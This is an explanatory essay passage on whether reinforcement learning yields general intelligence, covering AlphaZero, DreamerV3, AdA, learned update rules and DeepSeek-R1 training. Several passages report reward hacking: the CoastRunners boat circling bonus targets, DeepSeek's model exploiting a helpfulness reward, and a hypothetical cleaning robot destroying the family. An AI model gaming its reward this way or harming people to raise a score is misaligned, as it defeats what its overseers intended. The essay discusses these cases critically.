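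The argument goes wrong by treating reinforcement learning as a technique when, as people on AI forums often remark, it is a problem statement. The term can refer to a class of problems, and the class is extremely general because almost any task fits into it. Solving a billion-square maze and curing Alzheimer's disease both fit, but describing them as reinforcement learning problems doesn't bring anyone closer to solving them.

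A learning algorithm such as Q-learning is general in that we can run it on many problems without rewriting it. This generality is less useful the more time and data the algorithm needs for each problem. AIXI is the extreme case, since it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score but no computer can run it.

The trained policy may not be general at all. The finished table for the four-square maze works only in that maze, and more training there won't make it work elsewhere, because the table is already perfect for that maze.

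The argument's premises are about how general the class of reinforcement learning problems is, but its conclusion is about a system. The premises imply only that a reinforcement learner can be given any task, which is also true of a program that presses buttons at random. People who ask whether a system is an AGI usually want to know what it can do now or could learn to do in a reasonable time. That depends on the trained policy and on how efficient the algorithm is.

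The word "maximises" can be misleading. When Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's main textbook, describe an agent's goal as maximising reward, they mean that it always tries to increase its reward, not that it ever reaches the maximum. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes them on this.

Even the word "tries" accurately describes only the learning process. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about the common algorithms that adjust a policy directly, distinguishes a policy that gets a lot of reward from one that would choose reward over the task. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza might learn to pursue pizza rather than reward. The finished maze table contains only moves that led to reward during training, not a goal. Nothing guarantees that a trained policy will pursue the reward in a new environment.

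The claim that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI is plausible, but only because solving reinforcement learning would be about as hard as building AI. No algorithm can solve every reinforcement learning problem quickly. If the only reward is for entering the right 40-digit code and a wrong code gives no hints, every method needs about $5 \times 10^{39}$ attempts on average. "Solving reinforcement learning" must therefore mean learning efficiently in the kinds of environment that matter to us, and a system that could do this would be an AGI by most definitions.

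### Other universal formats

A universal format isn't enough to make a system general. Text prediction, like reinforcement learning, has a nearly universal format, since we can turn any question with a written answer into a passage to continue, such as "The shortest proof of this theorem is as follows". A program that always continued such passages correctly could answer any of these questions, but one that guessed each letter at random would be useless, even though it has the same format.

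Another universal format is exhaustive program search. The search goes through every possible program in order of length, gives each one more and more time to run, and stops at the first one that passes a test. If any program can do the task and the test is reliable, the search will eventually find one. A competent programmer could write this search in an afternoon, but running it is impractical unless a very short program can do the task, because there are about $10^{301}$ programs of just 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text.

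We can also translate each format into the others. To turn text prediction into reinforcement learning, we let the action be the next token and give a reward when it matches the real text. To turn reinforcement learning into text prediction, we ask a text predictor to continue the record of an agent that is earning a lot of reward. We can also use program search to look for the policy with the highest reward. Since each format can contain the others, a format's universality is no reason to think that systems that use it are more general than other systems.

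Bowling and colleagues suggest that any artificial system that could achieve everything we mean by goals would have to be maximising reward, at least implicitly. If so, every AGI would be a reinforcement learner in this sense, however its developers built it. But that wouldn't mean that every reinforcement learner is an AGI.

### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Agüera y Arcas's claim that language is an "AGI-complete" task resembles the argument about reinforcement learning, because both start from one task that seems to contain the others. But his claim is about what a system has to learn to predict text well, so it concerns a trained policy. It is therefore consistent with the existence of bad text predictors, whereas the claim that all reinforcement learners are general is refuted by a single bad one.

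Musser reports the objection that language and general reasoning seem to be separate faculties in humans, because people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between linguistic ability and reasoning. Today's models can also use other software for tasks they do poorly.

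The evidence from brain damage concerns whether reasoning needs language, so it doesn't really address his main claim, that mastering language brings reasoning with it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, raises a stronger objection about efficiency. He says a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they have.

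Whether a reinforcement learning task is AGI-complete depends on how much of the world it involves. The maze and Go are not AGI-complete, since a program can master either one and know nothing else. Running a large company for ten years might be, because the agent would have to negotiate, plan, understand customers and deal with whatever came up.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Part of the argument's appeal comes from defining reinforcement learning very broadly. The broadest definition includes any training in which an algorithm gets a numerical score and adjusts itself to improve it. Ordinary training on labelled examples then counts, since we can give a reward for each correct label, and so does pretraining a language model. This makes it easier to defend the claim that every task is a reinforcement learning task, but calling a system a reinforcement learner no longer distinguishes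 it from most other AI.

Some AI safety researchers define reinforcement learning more narrowly, using three conditions: some of the system's outputs must be better than others; nobody can supply the ideal output, even afterwards; and the system therefore has to explore, trying things out and repeating what works. Learning to play Go, control a damaged robot, prove theorems or found a company meets all three. Labelling photographs doesn't, because a person can supply the correct label, and neither does pretraining, because the next token is already in the text.

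*Clarifying RL* makes a different distinction, describing reinforcement learning as a framework for problems in which the engineer has no direct access to the environment. An engineer training a photo classifier has all the pictures and labels from the start, while one training a walking robot has to let it walk and see what happens.

A narrow definition of reinforcement learning doesn't cover every task, but it is more informative about a system. For example, a trained system's behavior is harder to predict when nobody can supply the ideal output. We can guess that a pretrained model will continue a news article in the same style. A program that taught itself Go will probably make a good move, but it is much harder to guess which one.

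Lambert and Gilbert distinguish three ways people talk about reinforcement learning: as a tool for improving systems, as a framework for describing them, and as a metaphor for general intelligence. In these terms, the argument rests on treating the framework's ability to describe many systems as evidence that the metaphor is accurate.

### Why a universal format is still useful

The format still has value for researchers. *Why Reinforcement Learning is Important* recommends stating a problem as simply as possible, without anticipating the solution, and says that reinforcement learning does this well for general AI problems. An engineer who starts by asking how to build a chess program will probably think about chess, but starting with observations, actions and a reward gives them a reason to look for methods that would also work on other problems.

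This view has historical support. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* criticises the reward hypothesis but credits it with starting the research programme that led to many of the field's most celebrated results. The paper considers reinforcement learning a good candidate for a general science of intelligent agents because it deals with the whole problem of an agent pursuing goals in an uncertain world. But it also warns that reinforcement learning's format has led researchers to design mostly agents that find a solution and then stop learning, and to pay less attention to agents that keep adapting.

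A common format also makes failures easier to compare. Osband and colleagues ran the same three algorithms on the memory test and the deep-sea grid without redesigning them for either, so they could tell that one algorithm lacked memory and another couldn't explore.

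## Whether maximising reward produces general ability: agents trained from scratch

In 2021 David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues at DeepMind suggested that an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might learn to talk, because in a complicated enough world it could get more pebbles by persuading people to help. This is a much bolder claim than saying that a program can learn to translate if it gets a point for every sentence it translates correctly, since the pebble collector gets no points for talking itself.

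*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes its own hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing one goal, from Sutton's reward hypothesis. If nobody can rank justice against happiness, that is a problem for Sutton's hypothesis, but it doesn't affect whether an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn to talk.

### Squirrels, kitchen robots and pebbles

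Suppose that everything a squirrel does serves to reduce its hunger. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff about where they are so that other squirrels don't steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and a kind of social intelligence therefore serve one goal. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot in the same way. It is rewarded only for cleanliness, but to maximise that reward it would have to recognise dirty dishes, pick up fragile ones, guess from conversation that a party is coming, and persuade small children to make less mess.

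The environment matters more than the reward in these examples. The best pebble collector needs only a good route on an empty grid with ten pebbles, but on Earth it might study tides, quarry rock and found a company. Silver and colleagues think that many rewards would lead to similar abilities in a rich environment, so designers wouldn't have to choose the reward carefully to get intelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts, and suggest that an agent would need this ability to maximise reward over a single long life in a sufficiently varied world.

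They make two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that any behaviour which maximises reward in a rich environment must include these abilities. This is close to true by definition, since a rich environment is one in which the abilities increase reward. The second, which they call a conjecture, is that powerful reinforcement learning agents would learn such behaviour in practice. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that one can construct environments where learning fails.

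TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. This criticism seems fair about the first claim, but the conjecture can be tested by building reinforcement learners and seeing what they learn.

The squirrel is also an awkward example. Squirrels live in the same world as people, and hunger has driven both for millions of years, but squirrels have never built machines to gather food. Silver and colleagues say that an agent's body and the size of its brain limit what it can learn, and they could use this to explain the difference. But then reward and a rich environment aren't enough by themselves, because much depends on the learner.

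### The cheapest way to get the reward

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the dishes, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to impose constraints from outside and recheck them whenever the family gets a new pet or baby. The robot can't learn by trial and error that killing is forbidden, because even one killing is unacceptable.

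This is a serious objection to using such a robot, but not obviously to the hypothesis, which is about ability rather than whether the robot will do what its owner wanted. A robot that could overpower a family and keep the kitchen clean indefinitely would be very capable.

A less dramatic but more damaging version of the objection is that a simple behaviour can earn as much reward as a sophisticated one, in which case the reward gives the agent no reason to become sophisticated. Smashing all the plates, for example, takes far less skill than washing them. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) describes a well-known case from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Bonus targets along the course were supposed to help the boats race, but the agent got its highest score by ignoring the race and hitting the targets. An environment that demands many abilities must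 therefore be both rich and free of easy shortcuts. Wild squirrels live in such an environment, since they can't reduce their hunger by editing a number, but simulated worlds often have shortcuts that their designers overlooked.

Glukhov also argues that reward maximisation describes people poorly. Typical innovators can expect to receive little of the wealth they create, and typical criminals earn less over a lifetime than they could have earned legally. Adding "calling" or "fulfilment" to the reward can rescue the theory, but after enough additions nobody can say what people are maximising or how they would know. This objection weakens the hypothesis as an explanation of human intelligence, but it matters less for artificial agents, because their designers write down the reward. Vamplew and colleagues raised the separate question of whether that reward should be one number.

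### Rewards that are hard to find

The pebble collector can't learn from a reward it never gets, and neither can a program that has to win a literary prize by typing random letters. The collector will probably find its first pebble by wandering around, but it won't start a quarrying company through random actions. It can learn to do that only if a series of smaller steps each brings in a few more pebbles.

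Suppose a task has twelve stages, and an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of getting from one stage to the next by luck. If it gets a reward at every stage and learns each one as soon as it reaches it, it needs about 1,200 attempts on average. If the only reward is at the end, it has to get through all twelve stages by luck in one attempt, which takes about $100^{12} = 10^{24}$ attempts on average.

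Designers can add intermediate rewards, such as points for capturing pieces in chess. As Rahme points out, this makes learning easier but builds in the designer's opinions about how to play, and the agent may exploit the added rewards, as the boat did.

Having a program play against itself is a neater solution. A Go program may get its reward only at the end of the game, but one side nearly always wins, even if both play at random. And because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, the learner wins some games and loses others at every stage of training. Few real-world tasks can be set up this way. Nobody has found a way for a program to learn to run a hospital, for example, by competing against itself.

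Old Atari video games illustrate the difficulty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must climb down ladders, cross a room and jump over a skull to score the first points. DeepMind's MuZero program, described below, scored far above people on most of the 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use, but scored zero on this one. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, became the first to beat the standard human score on all 57. It gave itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which kept it exploring when the game gave it no points. Even so, it needed about 78 billion frames (roughly 41 years of play at 60 frames per second) to pass the human score in a skiing game that penalises missed gates only at the end of the run.

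### One algorithm, a new network for every task

Silver and colleagues use AlphaZero, published in 2018, as their main example. It learned Go, chess and shogi using only the rules and games against itself. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They point out that this reward was enough for it to learn openings, endgames and how to trade influence for territory, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems.

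DeepMind used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a new network from random parameters for each:

| Game | Training time | Games of self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | 13 days | 140 million |

DeepMind played the games this quickly by running about 5,000 specialised chips at once. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. The chess network beat Stockfish in a thousand-game match, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, but it couldn't have made a sensible move in Go.

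AlphaZero's breadth is therefore a property of its learning algorithm. Even within one game, a network trained this way can have odd gaps in its ability. KataGo, for example, misjudges rings of stones, which lets a weak player beat it.

MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, had to learn its own model for predicting the consequences of its moves, whereas AlphaZero used the rules of the game to calculate them. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games. The same method also worked on the 57 Atari games, where its median score was about 20 times the human score. Despite that median, it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and again each game had its own network.

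DreamerV3 goes further in the same direction. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2025, tested it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and mazes seen in first person. This is impressive because reinforcement learning algorithms usually need an expert to adjust them for each new kind of problem. For example, if rewards in one task are a thousand times larger than in another, a step size that suits the first may be useless for the second. DreamerV3 automatically rescales quantities such as rewards.

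It also learns more from the same amount of experience. It first learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next and how much reward will follow. It then practises by trying out sequences of actions in the model rather than in the real environment.

DreamerV3's best-known result is in the building game *Minecraft*, where it was the first program to learn to get diamonds from scratch, with no human play to imitate. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a better pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and dig deep enough to find a diamond. Every copy that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

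The agent got a reward the first time it reached each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so it didn't need the $10^{24}$ attempts of the earlier example. Hafner and colleagues also helped it by making blocks break faster, because an agent that is still acting partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. The network that found diamonds had learned only *Minecraft*, and each of the other tasks needed a new network.

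### Training levels and new levels

Researchers usually train and test an Atari agent on the same game, so a high score may reflect a memorised sequence of moves. Karl Cobbe and his colleagues at OpenAI designed Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, to find out how often this happens. A program generates as many levels of each game as needed, with the same rules but different layouts. The researchers trained agents on a limited number of levels and then tested them on new ones.

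In their 2019 results, agents generally needed 500 to 1,000 training levels before they could cope with new levels at all. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In an earlier experiment with one of these games, CoinRun, agents still did noticeably worse on new levels after training on 16,000. A child can usually make a decent attempt at a new level of a game like this after finishing three.

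Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents got further and further through the sequence and seemed to be learning the game. When the researchers gave them levels in random order, most did terribly, because they had only learned to get through that particular sequence.

More variety and larger networks both helped, though. In many of the games, agents trained on more levels even did better on the training levels themselves, although they had practised each one less. So these experiments leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can produce skills that transfer, but they show that it usually won't unless the environment makes memorising harder than understanding. This fits Silver and colleagues' emphasis on rich environments. But an agent may need a lot of variety to learn even a modest skill, since Procgen tests only new levels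 of the same game.

### When generalisation is possible at all

The mathematics also gives some reason for caution. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) asked how similar environments must be for an agent to efficiently learn a policy that works in all of them. Learning is efficient in this sense if the experience needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of actions, the length of the task and the number of features that describe a situation.

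Suppose someone drives to work through the same city every day, but the traffic changes a little. One possible kind of similarity is that the same route from home is always best, or nearly so. If $\pi^*$ is the shared policy and $V_M^{s_0}(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $M$ from the starting point $s_0$, then for every $M$

$$V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_{\pi} V_M^{s_0}(\pi) - \alpha$$

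where $\alpha$ is a small shortfall. Malik and colleagues call this *Weak Proximity*. It also requires that the same action always has similar results and similar rewards in every environment.

They prove that this isn't enough. In the worst case, no algorithm can efficiently find a policy that works across the environments, even if each environment is easy to solve separately and the agent can try any action in any situation without first having to reach that situation. Part of the difficulty is that small differences add up. If each step gives 0.01 more reward in one environment than in another, the returns differ by 1 after a hundred steps, which in their setup is the whole range of possible returns.

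*Strong Proximity* requires the inequality to hold from every situation, not just from the start. For the driver, the best turn at each junction would have to be the same every day, even at junctions the driver reaches only after a mistake. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that generalises efficiently under this condition, as long as actions have no random effects.

These are worst-case results, and real families of tasks may be much easier than the ones in the proof. But the results show that an agent that can solve each of many similar-looking tasks can't always learn to solve them all together. Strong Proximity is also a demanding condition, because a new job rarely has the same right action in every situation as the last one.

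To analyse the problem from the agent's side, Rahme imagines an agent that must name the animal in each picture in as few guesses as possible. If it could train on every conceivable picture, a fixed answer for each would be perfect. But if it trains on a limited set, it will eventually mistake a cat for a dog. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture will then keep guessing "dog" forever, like the maze agent walking into the bricks, and even random guessing would do better.

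In Rahme's account, an agent that has seen only some of the possible environments doesn't know which one it is in now. Even if the screen shows everything else, the rules that apply this time are hidden. A good policy for new environments should therefore try things out and adjust to the results. This suggests a way around the strict conditions in the theorem, because a method of finding out what works might succeed everywhere even if no fixed set of moves does.

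### One network on unseen tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, learned such a method. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training it as a single network in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that can generate more than $10^{40}$ different tasks. The agent sees the world in first person and gets a goal, such as putting one object near another. Often the object it needs doesn't exist yet and has to be made from others. Each task has its own rules about what happens when objects touch, and the agent may not know them. For example, a purple cube and a yellow ball might turn into a black pyramid.

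AdA gets several tries at the same task. The world resets between tries, but the agent keeps its memory. On the first try it typically experiments with the objects. On later tries, if it has worked out the rules, it goes straight to the goal. Its parameters stay fixed, so all this learning takes place in its memory, as it does when GPT-6 Astra plays ARC-AGI-3.

The team tested AdA on tasks it hadn't trained on, including 30 designed by hand, and found that it adapted about as quickly as human players. They attribute this to the huge variety of training tasks, a network with a large memory, and a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's abilities. The curriculum is another way to deal with distant rewards, because an agent that always practises on slightly harder tasks regularly gets some reward.

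Of the systems in this section, AdA best supports the conjecture of Silver and colleagues, because it learned to run experiments without being programmed to, as a way of getting more reward. It is also the clearest case in which the trained policy itself, and not just the learning algorithm, can handle tasks that were not in its training.

The figure of $10^{40}$ tasks doesn't by itself show that AdA has general ability. There are also roughly $10^{40}$ ways to pick two 20-digit numbers, and a simple program can add any such pair. AdA's tasks are far more varied than sums, but they all involve moving around and combining simple objects under the same physics. AdA can't read, play chess or do anything else outside that world.

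### Can reinforcement learning design reinforcement learners?

Samuel Alexander replied to Silver and colleagues in a 2021 paper, *Can Reinforcement Learning Learn Itself?* He argues that an AGI should be able to design reinforcement learning agents, since people can. Silver and colleagues don't discuss this ability, and Alexander asks whether any environment's rewards would lead an agent to acquire it.

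An obvious candidate is an environment in which the agent submits a design for another agent and is rewarded for how good the design is. This requires a definition of "good". The Legg-Hutter score won't work because nobody can calculate it. A fixed list of test environments is practical, but it would reward designing agents that do well on the list, which may not be the same as designing good agents.

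In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues used the practical option. A learning rule, such as the Q-learning formula, determines how an agent changes after each experience. People usually write these rules by hand. Oh and colleagues replaced the rule with a second neural network, separate from the agent's own. This network takes in the agent's actions, its predictions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets that the agent is trained to move towards. They trained many agents with this rule and repeatedly adjusted the second network so that the agents would earn more reward.

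They developed one version of the rule on the 57 Atari games, where it outperformed the best rules that people had designed. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on Procgen, which they had not used to develop it. The rule also beat the published results there, including MuZero's. A second version, developed on a wider set of 103 environments, did even better on some other tests.

The system found a better rule for updating an agent, but people still chose the networks, the environments and the overall method. The newsletter onepercentrule therefore overstated the result when it described an AI that "invents better AI". The result also does not quite answer Alexander, because no agent in an environment decided to design another agent. An outer training process improved the rule by calculating which small changes would raise the reward. Still, the result is good evidence that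 maximising reward can produce part of a reinforcement learner, and that the part can work on games other than those used to find it.

What carries over from Atari to Procgen is only the rule. Each new agent begins with random parameters and knows nothing about any game.

### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that reinforcement learning agents trained in simulators were narrow. They write that these agents didn't move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones where the rewards seem ill-defined. Language models became far more general by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton think something was lost, because a system that imitates people can't easily discover what people don't know. For example, an AI trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by the spirits in things,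 and only experiments could teach it otherwise.

They want to combine the two advantages. Their agents would learn from one long stream of experience lasting months or years, rather than from the short, separate conversations a chatbot has. The agents would act through computers and instruments as well as by talking. Their rewards would be *grounded*, meaning based on the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who had eaten the cake, not from an expert who had only read the recipe.

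Silver and Sutton no longer rely on a single fixed reward, either. They accept that it doesn't seem to suit an assistant that people need to steer. They suggest a network that builds the reward from measurements relevant to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user is unhappy with the results, the network changes the combination.

This partly answers Glukhov, since a person stays involved and can correct the reward. But as he pointed out, the correction comes after the mistake. Grounded signals also allow shortcuts. Some heart drugs lower a patient's resting heart rate without making the patient any fitter, and an agent rewarded for a low heart rate would be rewarded whether or not the patient's fitness improved.

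Their evidence that the new era may have begun comes mainly from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check, started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker is an unusually good environment because its feedback on whether a proof is valid is immediate and always correct. Because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for doing without that data.

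### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the planned "superlearner" would discover all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, without pretraining. They work for Sequoia, which invested in the company, so they aren't independent. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that will run out, in an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

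Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, at a valuation of about $5 billion, and took on six "cofounders" in September. They include Oh, who will run its reinforcement learning. The company also has access to Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. None of this coverage describes a trained agent or an experimental result, and Ineffable confirmed the hires to Kahn but declined to say more.

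Three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar reached the level of top players, but it began by imitating human games. A superlearner would have to find everything out for itself, in a world much more complex than *StarCraft*.

Sutton has started a company too, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed believe that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its picture of the world. If they are right, an agent trained entirely in simulation will still have a lot to learn in the real world, and it will need an algorithm that can learn quickly there.

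Astra showed the most impressive learning of unfamiliar games in 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, but it is a language model that began with human text, so its score is not evidence for a superlearner. The best public evidence for agents trained from scratch still seems to be AdA, DreamerV3 and the learned rule.

### What is general in each system

| System | What stays the same across tasks | What starts afresh | Range |
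|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Algorithm and nearly all settings | The network, for each game | Three board games |
| MuZero | Algorithm | The network, for each game | Three board games and 57 Atari games |
| DreamerV3 | Algorithm and all settings | The network, for each task | Over 150 tasks in games and simulated control |
| Learned rule (2025) | The rule for updating an agent | The agent's network, for each environment | Atari, Procgen and several other game-like tests |
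| Procgen agents | The trained network | Nothing, for new levels | New levels of one game |
| AdA | The trained network | Only its memory, for each task | Unseen tasks in one generated world |

DreamerV3 and the learned rule are general as algorithms across much of what researchers can simulate with little compute, but nearly every task in that range runs much faster than real life, can restart after a failure and comes with a score. An engineer with a new problem of this kind has a good chance of getting a capable agent without redesigning anything, but has to train a new agent for each problem.

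The trained policies of AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 are about as narrow as Stockfish. The Procgen agents are slightly broader, and AdA is much broader than any of them. Only AdA is clearly adaptable in the sense used for people, since it can work out the rules of a new task within a few tries. But it would probably get only G.2, for mastering a family of related tasks, on the five-degree scale of generality that ranks AlphaGo lowest.

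Maximising reward has produced planning, exploration and even experimentation that nobody programmed, which is more than critics of the conjecture that reward is enough might have expected. But it hasn't yet produced, from scratch, a single policy that can do as wide a range of things as an early chatbot. Silver and colleagues can reply that no agent has yet had a rich enough environment. That may be true, but they could say the same after any failure. The reply would be more convincing if they could say in advance how rich an environment has to be. AdA suggests a way to measure progress, by training one network in an increasingly varied world and testing it at each stage on tasks from outside that world.

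## Where the breadth of language models trained with reinforcement learning comes from

AdA can work out the rules of an unfamiliar task within a few tries, but it can't read. A language model such as GPT-6 Astra can do both. Its breadth could come from the text it was pretrained on, the reinforcement learning that followed, or both.

### Breadth by imitation

A network can be broad without learning from rewards itself. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters that trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The team converted words, image patches, button presses and robot movements into tokens. Gato then learned to predict the next word or action in each recording, much as a language model learns to continue a text.

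For the simulated games and robots, the recordings came from reinforcement learning agents that specialised in those environments. The team kept only runs that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could achieve. Gato therefore got much of its skill from reinforcement learning indirectly, by copying agents that had learned through trial and error.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score or better in 23 Atari games, although the specialists still outperformed it. A version trained only on Atari beat the average human score in 44 games, so training on many kinds of task seems to have lowered Gato's Atari scores. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might fix this.

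These scores are evidence of breadth but not of adaptability, because Gato had trained on all of these tasks and each test began by showing it part of a successful demonstration. In that respect it resembles a collection of specialised programs, even though it is one network.

Language models imitate people's writing, which covers far more than 604 tasks. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is nearly 150 million books. Nobody had to list the tasks, because the text already contained arguments, recipes, computer programs and worked solutions to mathematical problems.

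### Learning from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this pretrained model, without first giving it examples of how to reason. The training questions came from fields such as mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and its final answer in the required places.

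For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The learning algorithm then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, ignoring the reward for format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, and it limits how far one update can go.

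The training did not require anyone to write example solutions. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also became much longer as it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

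But R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and was much worse at following instructions than at mathematics. To make a more useful assistant, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. The scores after each stage show fairly clearly what each one added:

| Model | AIME mathematics | Following instructions | Chat quality |
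|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning focused on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After more examples, including writing and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning focused on reasoning raised scores by 15 points in mathematics but only 0.3 points in following instructions. The last stage also rewarded answers that a second model predicted people would find helpful, and chat quality rose by 25 points. Reinforcement learning thus mostly improved what DeepSeek rewarded, with limited gains elsewhere.

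The reward for helpfulness was also less reliable than a mathematical check. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model tended to exploit the reward's flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning without a reliable way to check answers as an open problem. This seriously limits how much breadth can come from rewards, since most writing and advice can't be checked against a correct answer.

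DeepSeek credits pretraining with much of the model's potential. The pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the base model, before any reinforcement learning, could already produce plausible solutions for the algorithm to select from. Some of the web pages also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's post-training.

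### One attempt or a hundred

If the base model can already produce good solutions, reinforcement learning may only make them more frequent. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is $p$, then for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

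| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with 14 attempts because the trained model never solves the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning about images. For coding and images, the starting models had already been trained on instructions or worked solutions. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one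 set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest correct answers, because a model can sometimes guess a mathematical answer without solving the problem. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard questions from one test that the base model had answered correctly at least once. They also found that the base model could solve nearly every problem on the 2024 AIME that the trained model could.

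They concluded that this kind of training doesn't create new reasoning abilities, and that the base model limits what the trained model can do. But a model trained by *distillation*, in which it imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, beat its base model however many attempts each was given, presumably because the stronger model had supplied something new.

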